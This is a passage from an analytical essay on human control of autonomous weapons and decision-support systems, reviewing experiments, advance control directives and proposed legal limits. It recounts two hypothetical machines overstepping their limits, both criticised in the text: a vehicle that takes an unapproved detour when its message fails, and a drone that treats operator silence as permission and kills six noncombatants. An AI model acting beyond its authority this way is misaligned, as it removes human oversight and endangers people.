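Besides "bad apples", who kill deliberately, and "mad" ones, who have lost the ability to decide, Devitt describes "cooked" apples. These are good soldiers whose institution puts them in situations where they can't decide well, and who then take the blame or blame themselves.

Devitt expects such operators to cope in different ways. Some will trust the automatic functions too much, and perhaps stop feeling responsible. A disengaged operator may still see what is on the screen but no longer work out what it means. Others will work around the AI to regain some control and a better view of the situation. Those who do feel responsible may suffer moral injury. This is a conceptual argument that draws on earlier research, not an experiment, so we can't infer from it how common each response would be. Devitt also suggests that people may feel more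 responsible when they distrust the automation and less when they defer to it, but leaves this for future studies.

If that is right, commanders should be careful in how they treat operators who work around a system. An officer who keeps a private video feed open beside the official display may be slower and miss a useful alert, but may also be the only person on the shift who would notice the bicycle. The habit is also a sign that the display lacks something. If commanders forbid the second feed without finding out why the officer used it, the officer's easiest remaining option is to trust the plan.

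## Dividing moral decisions between people and machines: designs and experiments

Operators are less likely to trust a plan by default if someone has decided beforehand which moral decisions they will make and allowed time for them. Designers usually build a system that proposes plans, then ask what the operator needs to check them. Researchers at TNO and Delft University of Technology instead start by dividing the work between people and machines. They describe this division with team design patterns, which are reusable descriptions of who does what and who informs whom in the team.

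A moral decision involves several tasks, and different members of the team can do them. *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams* (van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) separates making the decision from moral supervision, which means noticing that a situation is morally sensitive. Somebody may also have to explain the moral side of the situation to whoever decides. If a machine is to act on people's values, somebody has to find out what those values are, which is called value elicitation. At the apartment building, software could spot washing on a balcony and alert the officer, who would then decide whether the soldiers may still shell the roof.

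### From advice to autonomy

In the simplest design, the machine only advises and the operator makes every decision, as the officer with the decision-support system does. The machine needs no model of moral values, but the operator still has as many decisions to make as without it, and its advice may influence those decisions.

In another design, the machine does routine work alone while the operator watches and takes over when something morally sensitive comes up. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a drone that searches an area at low altitude. When civilians appear on the video, the operator has to choose between a thorough search and the civilians' privacy, and may send the drone higher. An operator with too many drones to watch will miss some of these cases, and one with too little to do may stop paying attention. If nobody notices the civilians, the drone continues its low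 search without a human decision about their privacy.

The machine can also identify morally sensitive cases and pass them to the operator, who can do other work while it handles ordinary cases itself. Researchers call this dynamic task allocation. The machine needs only a rough model of moral values. In a hospital, for example, it must recognise that two patients needing the last bed is a moral problem, but it doesn't have to work out who should get it. When the operator receives a case, they need time to catch up with a situation they have not been following, and they depend on the machine's information about it.

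Finally, the machine can make the moral decisions itself. People answer questions about their priorities beforehand, software turns the answers into rules, and the machine applies them. The operator supervises and can revise the answers before the next operation. In 2020, van der Waa and colleagues thought that nobody could yet make this work. Machines have become far more capable since then, but even a capable machine can act on the wrong values if the questions are poor. With the invented figures for the apartment building, the machine would choose artillery for an officer who had said that a civilian death counts 1.2 times as much as a soldier's, and an approach on foot for one who had said 1.3. Few people could say which number matches what they believe.

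| Design | Who notices the moral question | Who decides it | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine advises | Operator | Operator | The advice sways the operator, who still has every case to decide |
| Operator watches and takes over | Operator | Operator | A busy or bored operator misses cases |
| Machine passes cases on | Machine | Operator | The machine keeps cases it should have passed on |
| Machine acts on elicited values | Machine | Machine, using rules based on people's answers | The rules don't fit the case |

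### Three measures of control

To compare these designs, researchers need some way to measure control. Van der Waa and colleagues proposed three measures in 2021:

- *The operator's experience of control.* Researchers ask operators whether they felt in control, in questionnaires and interviews.
- *Compliance with ethical guidelines.* An expert judges how many of the team's decisions follow the written rules, such as medical guidelines or rules of engagement.
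- *Agreement with the operator's own values.* Somebody can follow every rule and still do something they think is wrong, so researchers also compare the team's decisions with what the operator cares about.

Each measure can be misleading. Operators may feel in control of a machine that doesn't respond to them, and a team may comply with the guidelines by luck. High scores on all three wouldn't prove that the operator has control, because a machine that happened to act in line with the operator's values would behave just as well with its controls disconnected. A test of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition would detect such a machine, but none of the experiments below included that test.

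For military teams, van Diggelen and colleagues replace compliance with "moral ability", meaning that the decision maker had enough expertise, time and awareness of the situation. This seems sensible for cases like the apartment building, where the rules leave the hardest question open and an expert could not simply mark the officer's answer right or wrong.

### Health professionals in a simulated pandemic

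Van der Waa and colleagues tried three of the designs with seven health professionals in the Netherlands. The task in each round was to assign 16 simulated patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or home. There were too few beds, and patients got worse while they waited. Participants first worked alone, then with a machine that advised them, then with one that assigned some patients itself and left the others to them, and finally with one that assigned all the patients according to values the participants had stated earlier.

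Participants felt most in control when the machine only advised, and five of the seven ranked this design first. But when the advice differed from their own opinion, many took this as a sign that they should change their decision. One said, "All those other doctors probably know best." The advice actually came from ten non-experts, who had assessed the patients without any limit on beds, so the professionals felt in control even while deferring to people who knew less than they did.

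When the machine handled some of the patients, work went faster, but most participants found it hard to keep an overview. Every patient the machine sent to intensive care took up a bed that one of a participant's own patients might need. The same problem would arise in war. If a machine assigns the only armoured vehicle to a routine supply run, the officer at the apartment building has lost an option before they have to make the moral decision.

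All seven participants were uncomfortable when the machine acted alone. None felt that stating their values beforehand had given them control, even though some noticed the machine was following their answers. They also felt less responsible for the patients. Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that people feel less in control when the effects of their choices come late. That is plausible, but participants also couldn't overrule the machine in this round, which may have bothered them more than the delay. Everyone also did the rounds in the same order, so tiredness or practice may have affected the comparison.

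The professionals ignored most of the explanations, mainly because they felt short of time. One said that reading an explanation in the last round meant missing three other patients. Those who did read explanations often wanted to know why the machine disagreed with them. Afterwards, all the professionals called the explanations useful, so designers who only ask operators what they value could easily build a feature that operators rarely use.

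### The same task with 21 lay people

Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*, used a revised version of the task with 21 people who had no medical background. The experiment took place in February 2021, when Dutch hospitals feared that they would soon have to ration beds. Participants again had 16 patients per round, with three intensive-care beds and six ward beds. They worked alone first, then tried the three designs in random order. An ambulance nurse with over 20 years' experience had judged beforehand which decisions for each patient complied with the guidelines.

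Overall, only 54% of decisions complied. Compliance was highest when the participant and the machine divided the patients, and second highest when the machine advised the participant. It was significantly lower when the machine acted alone, and about as low when the participant acted alone. More simulated patients also survived when the machine advised or the two divided the patients than when the machine acted alone.

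According to the study's summary, participants could exercise more control when the machine advised them or shared the work. But their own ratings of control did not differ significantly between the designs. If those ratings are accurate, people felt about as much in control of a machine that followed the guidelines badly as of one that followed them better, which is a good reason not to rely only on how much control operators feel they have.

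The compliance figure also needs careful interpretation, because the nurse judged each patient separately, without knowing how many beds were free. If a participant sent a very ill but otherwise fit patient to the ward to save the last intensive-care bed for a sicker patient, the study would count this as a violation, although it might save a life. Van den Bosch and colleagues think some participants did this, but can't tell how often. An officer who holds back a weapon or a vehicle for later could look just as bad if an expert judged each decision separately.

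The measure of personal values failed. Before using the three designs, participants said whether age, sex, family and profession should affect who gets a bed. On a scale from −1 to +1, the average agreement between these answers and the decisions ranged from −0.22 to 0.12, indistinguishable from zero. Van den Bosch and colleagues mainly blame the questionnaire, whose abstract questions may not have made people think hard about what they valued. That can't be the whole explanation, because agreement was no better (−0.14) when the machine decided alone, using rules that included the participant's own answers. The patients' symptoms and the shortage of beds probably affected the decisions much more than the answers did.

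Van den Bosch and colleagues suggest that control exercised beforehand contributes little to meaningful human control, but their results support only the narrower conclusion that this set of rules worked badly. In one of their examples, a moderately ill librarian of 28 starts with 2 points for his symptoms. He loses 0.8 because he is unfit and because the participant would favour patients who are older, female, married or in a caring profession. With a total of 1.2, he is sent home. Better rules or better questions might have produced better decisions.

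### Firefighting with Brutus and Titus

*Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) tested robots that pass some decisions to a person. The 72 participants, recruited from a university and personal contacts, each led two simulated rescues in a burning building, one with a robot called Brutus and one with another called Titus. The robots searched 14 offices for victims and fires. Before each important decision, the robot scored how morally sensitive the decision was and used the score to choose whether to make it alone or ask the participant. The participant could always change who decided.

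The scores came from formulas that Verhagen and colleagues had fitted to the answers of 54 people in a survey, with advice from Rotterdam firefighters. One formula was for sending firefighters in to rescue a critically injured victim. If the temperature is above the safety threshold and the victim is far from the source of the fire, it becomes

sensitivity = 6.47 − 0.05 × minutes until the building may collapse.

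With 40 minutes left, the score is 4.47. One robot handed the participant every decision scoring above 3.5, so it would hand over this one. The other handed over only decisions scoring above 5.0, so it would make this one itself.

| | Less autonomous robot | More autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions passed to the participant | 70.6% | 18.6% |
| Moral trust in the robot (0 to 7) | 5.81 | 5.44 |
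| Control score | 50.6% | 46.9% |

Participants had more moral trust in the less autonomous robot, meaning that they rated it as more ethical and sincere. They also had more control over it, although the difference was small and partly follows from how Verhagen and colleagues defined control. A participant's control score was the lowest of their scores on five components, including awareness of the situation and felt responsibility. Another component was whether participants took back decisions with a sensitivity between 4.2 and 5.0. Only the more autonomous robot kept such decisions, so participants could fail to take them back only with that robot.

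Participants took back an average of 27% of those decisions. Only 53% noticed any difference between the robots, although one passed on nearly four times the share of decisions that the other did. This is worrying for any design that relies on the operator to correct the machine's choices. Participants took decisions back more often when the robots showed them the possible consequences of each option, but this did not significantly raise the control score.

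*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tests how much choice people need to feel responsible. In an online experiment, 274 people supervised a simulated delivery drone through ten critical situations. Software offered them six, four, two or only one of the possible actions. In the last situation, the drone crashed whatever they did. People offered only one action felt less responsible for the outcome than those offered more, but it made no difference whether the others had two, four or six.

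Designers could therefore remove clearly bad options without making operators feel less responsible. But the result also means people may feel fully responsible for a choice that software has largely made for them.

### What hospitals and fires can show about combat

These simulations can reveal problems that don't depend on the setting. People lose track when a machine uses up resources they share with it, and they may not notice how many decisions it keeps. Soldiers could run into both problems. The simulations are less useful for estimating how large the effects would be among soldiers, because the groups were small and hardly any participants were trained for the task. Military training might reduce such errors, just as the West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, but combat might make them worse.

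The moral questions differ too. In triage and firefighting, everyone is trying to save lives, whereas an officer may have to kill some people deliberately and put others at risk. Participants also saw their simulated patients recover or die within minutes, but the officer may never learn who was in the building.

Most importantly, decisions in hospitals and at fires don't involve an enemy, and Van Diggelen and colleagues count enemy tactics among the things that make military decisions distinctive. Suppose a machine stops and calls the operator whenever it detects a civilian. An enemy who discovers this could use civilians to hold up an attack, or trigger more calls than the operator can handle. An enemy could also jam the link to the operator, so that the machine can't pass the case on.

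Van Diggelen and colleagues ran a trial with eight soldiers, who walked on a treadmill through a virtual town with an unarmed robot dog. An explosion had damaged a block of flats, and the team had to find victims and look for possible attackers. Some soldiers thought human control was important but did not want to approve many of the robot's actions. They also felt less in control when the robot was out of sight. The trial also revealed that the robot could miss a victim whom a standing soldier would see, because its camera was only about 70 centimetres above the ground. The trial did not compare ways of dividing the moral decisions, so it can't show which would work best for soldiers.

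### Who decides what counts as a moral question?

If the robot misses a victim, it can't pass on a decision about that victim. Even when it sees everything, no person will think about the cases it doesn't pass on. The main objection to dynamic task allocation is that a machine is already making a moral decision when it decides which cases are morally sensitive. Van Diggelen and colleagues seem open to this objection on their own terms. They want machines to make no moral decisions, and they count passing on a decision as a moral decision. Yet in one of their patterns, a machine recognises moral sensitivity and a person does only the rest.

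The triage study from 2021 shows how much can depend on which decisions the machine passes to a person. The machine gave severely ill patients 3 points and moderately ill ones 2, then added or subtracted 0.25 for each of the participant's preferences. Patients with at least 2.5 points qualified for intensive care. If a participant favours people under 60, parents and health workers, a moderately ill nurse of 40 with children gets 2.75 points and goes to intensive care. A severely ill man of 70 with no children and no medical job gets 2.25 and goes to the ward. Many doctors would want to make that decision themselves, but the machine passed patients on only if they had the same score and there was one bed left. In the later study, Van den Bosch and colleagues had the machine also pass on patients whose scores were within half a point of each other. The designers chose which cases to treat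 as moral decisions, and they could change that choice.

The firefighting formulas can give a decision a higher sensitivity score when there is one known victim than when there are several. When the question is whether to send firefighters in to find the source of the fire, one victim adds 3.76 to the score, but several add only 3.26. If the building can stand for another 100 minutes and the temperature is close to the safety threshold, the score is 5.34 with one victim and 4.84 with several. The more autonomous robot would therefore ask a person when there is one victim but decide by itself when there are several. This is probably an accident of the survey data rather than a deliberate choice. Verhagen and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is objectively correct. They treated 4.2 as appropriate because people in the survey became uncomfortable with a machine making decisions that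 scored above that level.

One reply is that people drew the line, so the machine only carries out their decision. This is convincing if the line is concrete, because a machine told to ask before anyone fires within 200 metres of a house has little to interpret. The reply is much weaker if the line is a threshold on a sensitivity score, because even the designers may not know which cases will fall below it.

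Designers could also make the machine refer more cases to the operator, but reviewing them takes time. Suppose that 20 of the 200 cases in a shift are morally sensitive (all figures here are invented). A machine that flags 18 of them, along with 18 ordinary cases, gives the operator 36 to review. With a lower threshold, it might flag 19 sensitive cases but also 90 ordinary ones, for a total of 109. At four minutes each, the reviews would take over seven hours instead of less than two and a half. The operator would see only one more sensitive case, and may start to skim because most of the flagged cases are ordinary.

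The objection is right that sorting cases is a moral task, but it doesn't show that people would do it better than machines. A tired operator watching 20 drones will miss sensitive cases too, and the machine will then decide those by default. Researchers could compare operators and machines by giving both the same recorded cases and asking a panel with plenty of time which ones needed a person to decide, but none of these experiments did that.

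Commanders could also have someone check a random sample of the cases the machine kept. In the example with 36 flagged cases, the machine keeps 164, including two it should have passed to a person. Checking 20 of the 164 would find at least one of these mistakes about 23% of the time, and doing so for seven similar shifts would find at least one about 84% of the time. The designers could then change which cases the machine passes on, but too late to help the people whose cases it had already decided.

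## Deciding in advance and limiting what the machine may do

Commanders can settle many moral questions before an operation starts by deciding how the machine should treat certain kinds of cases. They can also limit what the machine may do, so that the questions they haven't settled are unlikely to come up.

### Fresh facts or time to think

An operator with real-time control can use everything the sensors show, but may have only seconds to decide. A commander with prior control can spend a week deciding and consult lawyers and people who know the area, but has to guess what conditions will be like when the weapon is used. *Normative Epistemology for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021) illustrates this trade-off with an archer who senses the wind and shoots during a lull. How much control the archer has depends on how long the arrow flies and what could change before it lands.

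Some facts age quickly. Suppose there is a 2% chance in any ten minutes that a family slips into the apartment building unseen. (The figure is invented.) If the officer decides ten minutes before the strike, the risk that this has happened is 2%. If a commander decides 12 hours before, which is 72 periods of ten minutes, the risk is

1 − 0.98⁷² = 77%.

Whether a building is empty can change overnight, so nobody can decide that the evening before. How much risk soldiers should take to spare a family doesn't change as quickly, and an officer under fire is badly placed to think about it. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and using real-time control for last-minute adjustments. This makes sense if people settle questions of value in advance and leave checking the facts until shortly before acting.

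In one design, someone decides before a surveillance flight that the drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows this limit during the mission. A variant has several people set such limits at different times. Another adds a human check just before the machine acts, which would suit the apartment building case best because the officer could still react to a face at the window.

Prior control needs its own kind of information because, as Boardman and McNeish point out, planners have to anticipate the moral and legal problems that might arise. Their NATO group drafted a requirement that a system help trained people understand the likely future situation in which it will act unsupervised. For that purpose, how often children play in a street at eight in the morning matters more than whether a child is there now.

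Earlier design choices also determine what an operator can do. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) contrasts control that designers build in beforehand with a "finger on the button" that lets someone end an attack in an emergency. The button works only if designers have given it a communications link that keeps working under jamming.

### The torpedo, the mine and the armed vessel

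When people decide in advance what a machine will do, they may still leave part of the decision to the machine. Guided torpedoes, intelligent mines and armed unmanned vessels differ in how much is left to them and in how much can change after people give the instruction.

| Weapon | What people settle | What the machine settles | What may change meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided torpedo | Attack this ship | How to steer | Little, in a run of a few minutes |
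| Intelligent mine | Attack a ship with this sound | Whether a sound matches | The ship may be carrying prisoners, or the war may have ended |
| Armed vessel | Attack any threat | What counts as a threat | Who is at sea, and why |

The mine's instruction is exact but may be badly out of date. The vessel's main problem is a vague instruction. A fast boat that ignores radio calls could belong to attackers, smugglers or frightened fishermen, and the instruction does not define which signs are enough to make it a "threat".

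Van Diggelen and colleagues ask whether the machine has some freedom in interpreting the command. One way to find out would be to show 20 experienced officers the same recorded contacts and ask which ones the command covers. If they nearly always agree, there is little left for the machine to interpret. If they disagree about the fast boat, the machine's response to it will depend on a choice the commander did not make. The commander could then narrow the command, for example to attacking only vessels that have fired on the fleet.

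Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, doubts that it matters morally whether a person picks each target. Suppose one operator targets someone who wears an enemy uniform, carries a rocket launcher and is approaching a friendly base. Another draws a box on a map and tells a machine to attack anyone in it who meets the same description. If the data are equally good, Davidovic sees no significant moral difference. This is convincing for distinction, since both operators used the same reasons to identify a combatant, but less convincing for proportionality, because the description doesn't cover who else may be near the target.

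### Advance control directives

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) bases its model for prior control on the advance care directives used in medicine. Since the 1970s, patients have been able to use these directives to state what treatment doctors should give or withhold once the patient can no longer decide. A patient might refuse tube feeding, for example. An advance control directive would similarly set out what an autonomous system may do when nobody can usefully supervise it because it acts too fast, acts too slowly to hold anyone's attention, or is one of too many systems to watch.

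Commanders would prepare the directive in simulation, with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulation would slow down a cyber defence that acts in milliseconds and speed up an underwater patrol that lasts for months, so that people could judge both at human speed. Devitt lists nine kinds of content: a description of the machine, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out, legal obligations, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, safety procedures, what to do with a damaged machine, and records for later review. The directive should also cover failures to act, including whether an unmanned vessel on a secret patrol should give away its position to help a stranded boat.

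A commander's signature, like a patient's on a consent form, doesn't prove that the decision was informed. Devitt argues that a commander who received only part of the relevant information hasn't made a free decision and can't be fully responsible for it.

Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives make little difference to the outcomes that matter, because patients' conditions change quickly and conversations beforehand rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. But Devitt argues that people can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that it won't change its mind. Medical directives also have two advantages, however. Doctors and relatives can interpret a directive when it doesn't fit the situation, and patients decide about their own bodies, whereas the people in the apartment building have no say in the directive that may kill them.

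### A directive for the apartment building

Suppose the officer's commander expects the enemy to jam the radio tomorrow and wants the guns to be able to protect the soldiers anyway. The evening before, the commander signs this invented directive for the software that will control the guns:

1. Mission: stop gunfire at our soldiers.
2. Area and time: the eight marked streets, from 06:00 to 09:00. Shut down at 09:00.
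3. Targets: people on a roof who have fired at our soldiers within the last two minutes.
4. Civilians: do not fire if the estimated chance that civilians are in the building is above 5%.
5. Supervision: ask the officer whenever the link works. The officer may forbid any strike but may not relax these limits.
6. Doubt: if this directive does not cover the situation, hold fire and try to report.
7. Responsibility: the commander answers for the limits, the manufacturer for testing the estimate, and the officer for strikes approved over the link. Record every reading and every shot.

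The directive works in the original case. The system puts the chance of civilians at 15%, above the 5% limit, so the guns don't fire. They also wouldn't fire on a fighter who put down his rifle ten minutes ago to wash. If the guns shell 20 buildings that are each right at the limit, on average one of them will have civilians inside, and six civilians will die. A commander who signs the directive has to face that total, which an officer judging one building at a time may never add up.

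The directive fails if a family is hiding in the cellar with their phones off. The system estimates a 3% chance that civilians are present and the guns fire, because the fourth clause can limit only the estimated danger.

It also fails if a neighbour runs into the street shouting that three families are inside. The officer would understand at once that the situation has changed. Software that only counts people and phones would register one more person in the street, so it would not apply the clause about doubt. An instruction to stop in unforeseen situations works only if the machine can recognise them. A more capable system might understand the neighbour, but it would then have to judge whether he was telling the truth, without instructions from the commander on how to do so.

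Suppose two wounded soldiers are bleeding in the street and the estimate is 6%, above the commander's 5% limit. The guns don't fire, and the soldiers die. The commander may have intended this, or may have chosen 5% without considering such a case. Holding fire is often the safer default for civilians, but choosing it is still a decision about who bears the risk.

The commander could add clauses about neighbours and wounded soldiers. Each would fix one problem but make the directive as a whole harder to understand. An enemy who worked out the two-minute rule could also exploit it by pausing whenever the guns were ready. Soldiers have long known that detailed plans break down in battle. Devitt mentions Goose Green in the Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led to disaster for the British.

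### From control to command

Armies deal with this problem among people through mission command, a practice going back to the Prussian army in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and leave them to work out how. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating machines in a similar way and replacing the phrase "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command". The paper takes its phrase from Devitt but uses it differently. Devitt's directive authorises a set of actions for particular scenarios. Hepworth and colleagues would have the commander state a purpose, a desired result and some limits, and let the machine work out how to proceed, perhaps by passing parts of the mission to other machines.

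Critics of close control argue that it wastes the speed that makes autonomy useful and depends on radio links that an enemy will attack. Armies already assign responsibility through command, so a general answers for a battalion without approving every shot.

The main example is a fictional unmanned vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander picks one of three routes, tells the vehicle to put concealment ahead of speed, and orders it to report with a recommendation if changing route would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree then blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle reports this, but the message doesn't get through at first, so it takes the detour without waiting. The commander approves once the message arrives.

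That vehicle exceeded its authority when nobody could check it. Most commanders would probably be pleased with it, but the same behaviour would be alarming in a weapon. If the guns at the apartment building could exceed the 5% limit on civilian risk because the radio had failed and soldiers were in danger, the limit would not protect civilians. A commander would have to tell the machine which limits it may exceed for the sake of the mission. These might include a limit on travel time but not one on danger to civilians.

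Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, a central part of mission command, doesn't apply to machines. However, an earlier assessment answered "yes and no" to whether machines can follow a commander's intent and show disciplined initiative, and they use the story to change that answer to "yes". The story isn't evidence for this, because its writers made the machine succeed. Human subordinates also share a commander's training and culture, and can explain themselves to a court afterwards. The analogy with a general and a battalion is weak until engineers find something that serves the same purposes for machines.

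### Extending the will or handing it over

Wood (2026) makes the stronger claim that people can control a weapon even if nobody can supervise or recall it after launch, as long as they set the rules it follows. Someone who sets a thermostat controls the heating without touching it again, and a soldier who throws a grenade controls it without knowing where each fragment will land.

Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that recognises tanks by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. Users who know this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or send it at night when farmers are asleep. They can also rely on physical limits, since a weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city 50 miles away. Each limit removes possible outcomes, until what the weapon may do is close to what its users want. He calls this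 a "will-extending" system.

Adding sensors can also help, but less so if they share a weakness. Radar, a microphone and a vibration sensor may all mistake a bulldozer for a tank, because both are metal, loud and heavy. Wood sensibly suggests adding a camera where both vehicles are present.

Wood contrasts such weapons with "will-offloading" systems, typically decision support, in which the software makes a recommendation and the person defers to it, doing little more than pressing buttons. He grants that good design and training can prevent this. If he is right, a commander who sends an unsupervised weapon against tanks in an empty desert may be more in control than an officer who approves artillery strikes on a screen. This challenges the common assumption that having a person in the loop is always safer.

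Deciding early does not guarantee independent thought. The commander may have copied the area, the hours and the 5% limit from planning software, and so handed the decision to a machine a day before the officer could have. Wood's standard for control is also low. He writes that someone who fires blindly into the air still controls the gun, only negligently. His argument gives good grounds for holding the users of an unsupervised weapon responsible, but it doesn't show that they made a careful moral decision. He treats whether a particular use is permissible as a separate question. He also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, because nobody can know beforehand what rules they will end up following.

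### The drone that ran out of time

In an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point, the legal scholar Lena Trabucco imagines a Reaper drone that detects enemy forces in a vehicle on a remote road. It predicts that they will reach a residential area in 15 seconds and sends its operators a request to strike. The operator is still thinking with three seconds left, and with one second left the drone fires before getting an answer, killing six noncombatants.

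Trabucco expects the public to ask the wrong question, namely whether the operator had meaningful control. Developers had set the boundaries of the drone's behaviour, and a campaign planner had authorised it to strike in remote areas. People could have exercised judgement at either stage, when they had more than 15 seconds.

Two earlier choices seem to have mattered most. The first was letting the drone treat silence as permission. With the opposite default, the six people would have lived. The second was limiting the drone to remote areas, which created the deadline. At 60 kilometres an hour, the vehicle would have been 250 metres from the boundary when the alert came and about 17 metres from it when the drone fired. Forbidding strikes on any vehicle about to reach houses would have removed the time pressure. Limits need a margin, because without one the machine may rush to act just before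 they apply.

Davidovic has two more doubts about relying on the operator. The first, a practical one, is that some systems work worse with a person in the loop. Examples are ship defences that must react faster than people can, and groups of hundreds of drones that adjust to one another. If safety is the reason for including a person, it is hard to justify including one who makes the system less safe.

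The other doubt is that testing can make an operator's agreement mean less. Suppose that test operators distrust correct target identifications whenever something that looks like a school bus is nearby or a light flashes in the corner of the screen. The developers remove these distractions, and the operators agree with the machine more often. By the time the system passes its tests, its makers have adjusted the display until people accept the output. Removing the flashing light is surely an improvement, but removing things that look like school buses could hide a real one on another street. Testers could guard against this by also planting wrong identifications and rejecting any change that makes operators worse at catching them.

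Neither argument makes the operator useless. In Trabucco's story, the operator was still deliberating and might have refused.

### Limits on targets, area and time

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants limits that apply regardless of what a commander would choose. It would ban autonomous weapons whose effects people can't adequately predict and those that target people. For other autonomous weapons, it would restrict the types of target, how long and over what area a weapon may operate, and how many attacks it may make. It would also keep these weapons out of places where civilians are present and, as Devitt reports, require effective supervision with timely intervention and deactivation.

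Restrictions on area and time reinforce each other. Suppose that two civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre, and that an anti-tank weapon mistakes 1% of them for tanks. (These figures are invented.) The expected number of mistakes is

2 × area × hours × 0.01.

A weapon that searches four square kilometres for six hours will make 0.48 mistakes on average, or about one every two missions. If it searches one square kilometre for half an hour with the same software, it will make 0.01, because it will meet one civilian vehicle instead of 48.

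The Red Cross ban would forbid the sample directive because its targets are people on a roof. This would prevent the deaths in the cellar, but it might lead to soldiers' deaths when the radio fails.

Van Diggelen and colleagues prefer limits on use to a general ban, which they worry could send soldiers into a line of fire that a robot could have faced instead. They would identify the conditions in which a particular system behaves acceptably and use it only in those conditions. Navies already do this with the Goalkeeper gun, because falling debris does less harm in open water and targets are easy to identify there. Armies could likewise keep armed ground robots on open battlefields and out of towns. For some systems no acceptable conditions exist, so the limits amount to a ban.

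These limits work best at sea or in a desert, where conditions change little and there are few civilians. Hard moral decisions mostly come up in towns, where the same limits would keep the machine out and leave the decisions to people.

### High control unless states agree otherwise

Amoroso and Tamburrini start from the question of who should have to justify an exception. They distinguish five levels of human control, which they adapt from earlier work:

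| Level | Who does what |
|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack |
| 2 | Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it |
| 4 | Software selects and attacks, and a person can stop it |
| 5 | Software selects and attacks with no further human part |

Levels 1 and 2 would be the default for every weapon. Less human control would be lawful only if states had agreed on an exception specifying what the weapon attacks, where it operates and how it works. Level 4, for example, might be acceptable for guns that only shoot down incoming missiles. Level 5 would be unacceptable unless the area and time were so narrow that the user was really choosing the targets, as when someone fires a salvo at one particular line of tanks and the missiles divide the tanks among themselves.

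The British Brimstone missile could search for targets by itself inside a box that a person had drawn. That mode did not fit Britain's rules of engagement in Afghanistan, so in 2007 the Royal Air Force urgently asked for a version that let a person select the target with a laser. Davidovic and Wood could accept the self-searching mode if the description of the target was good enough, but Amoroso and Tamburrini think it lacks a link between the person and the choice of target.

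Their default covers weapons that nobody has invented yet, whereas a list of prohibitions leaves gaps. But states have just struggled to agree even on what to call their talks, so they might take years to agree on an exception for a weapon that protects civilians. The level also specifies only who makes the final decision, so an officer who chooses from a list in 20 seconds would satisfy the default. Level 2 includes much of the decision support that Wood considers most likely to take over a person's judgement.

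### Before, during and after use

No single limit covers all these failures, so Boardman and McNeish recommend oversight at every stage of a system's life. They use a framework from earlier research, with examples that include the following:

| | Before use | During use | After use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance | Legal review of the weapon | Rules of engagement; legal advice to commanders | Review of whether the policy worked |
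| People and organisations | Training; division of tasks | Procedures; records of who is responsible | Analysis of serious incidents; reports of misuse |
| Technology | Testing; checks on training data | Limits for the mission; watching for unexpected behaviour | Data for retraining the software |

Testers could find out before the operation whether the sensors detect people in the apartment building's cellars, but checking whether a "5% chance" was really 5% or nearer 20% would require counting the dead afterwards. Testers must start again whenever the software is retrained, since a directive they tested with last month's version may not suit the new one. Boardman and McNeish also warn that people can control each system separately and still lose control of the combination, for example when one program's estimate feeds another program's plan.

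Spreading oversight over so many people makes it easier for each of them to blame the others, as the engineer and the officer could over the cellar. Devitt proposes that one commander sign the directive, and that the next commander up must understand it and accept ultimate responsibility. This helps as long as there are few directives. Devitt expects armies to build up a library of documents that they can update and reuse, which would save a lot of work but would also make it easy to sign an old directive for a street it wasn't written for. A commander with 40 directives to sign in an afternoon could have too little time to consider each one, like the operator with 30 plans an hour.

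### What restraint costs

Several of these authors think that close human control gives away a military advantage. Like Hepworth and colleagues, Trabucco argues that requiring a person to approve each attack defeats the purpose of an autonomous weapon. An enemy may also refuse such limits.

The objection is strong for missile defence, where a two-second delay can sink a ship. People can approve that use beforehand, and even Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it. The objection is weaker at the apartment building, where the soldiers are behind cover and the officer has minutes to decide. Acting faster helps only if the action is right, and the drone in Trabucco's story gained a few seconds by killing six people whom its operator might have spared.

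Slower weapons can also benefit both sides. Amoroso and Tamburrini point out that if opposing autonomous weapons react to each other faster than people can follow, they could start or widen a conflict that neither government wants. An army that requires a person to approve an attack after a warning may lose some engagements to a faster enemy, but its government has a chance to notice a mistake before the other side responds.

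## Tools and training that support the operator's judgement

Operators who decide badly gain little from a chance to notice a mistake. Some researchers therefore leave the decision with the operator and try to improve it, either by changing what the machine shows or by training the operator. Some of these proposals may only be better forms of explanation, timely information, or inspection and override. Most also require the operator to think more, and operators may not have time for that in combat.

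### One drone and four screens

*Meaningful human control of drones* (Steen, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2022) describes a fictional peace mission in which two soldiers use an unarmed drone to watch an area where insurgents are active. One soldier leads the team, and the other follows the drone's cameras on a tablet. The drone flies itself, but people decide whether someone it finds is a combatant, and that decision may later lead to the use of force. The paper sketches four versions of the tablet's support system, each based on a different theory of ethics.

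The utilitarian version weighs good outcomes against bad ones. When the drone can't classify an object, the tablet shows a small green bar for benefits to local civilians and a large red bar for risks to the soldiers. The operator can recalculate the bars for the next hour and kilometre, or for up to 48 hours and 100 kilometres. The drone chooses its own altitude with a similar sum, in which *t* is the troops' safety, *p* the attitude of the local people and *r* the drone's ability to return to base:

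score = 5*t* + 3*p* + *r*

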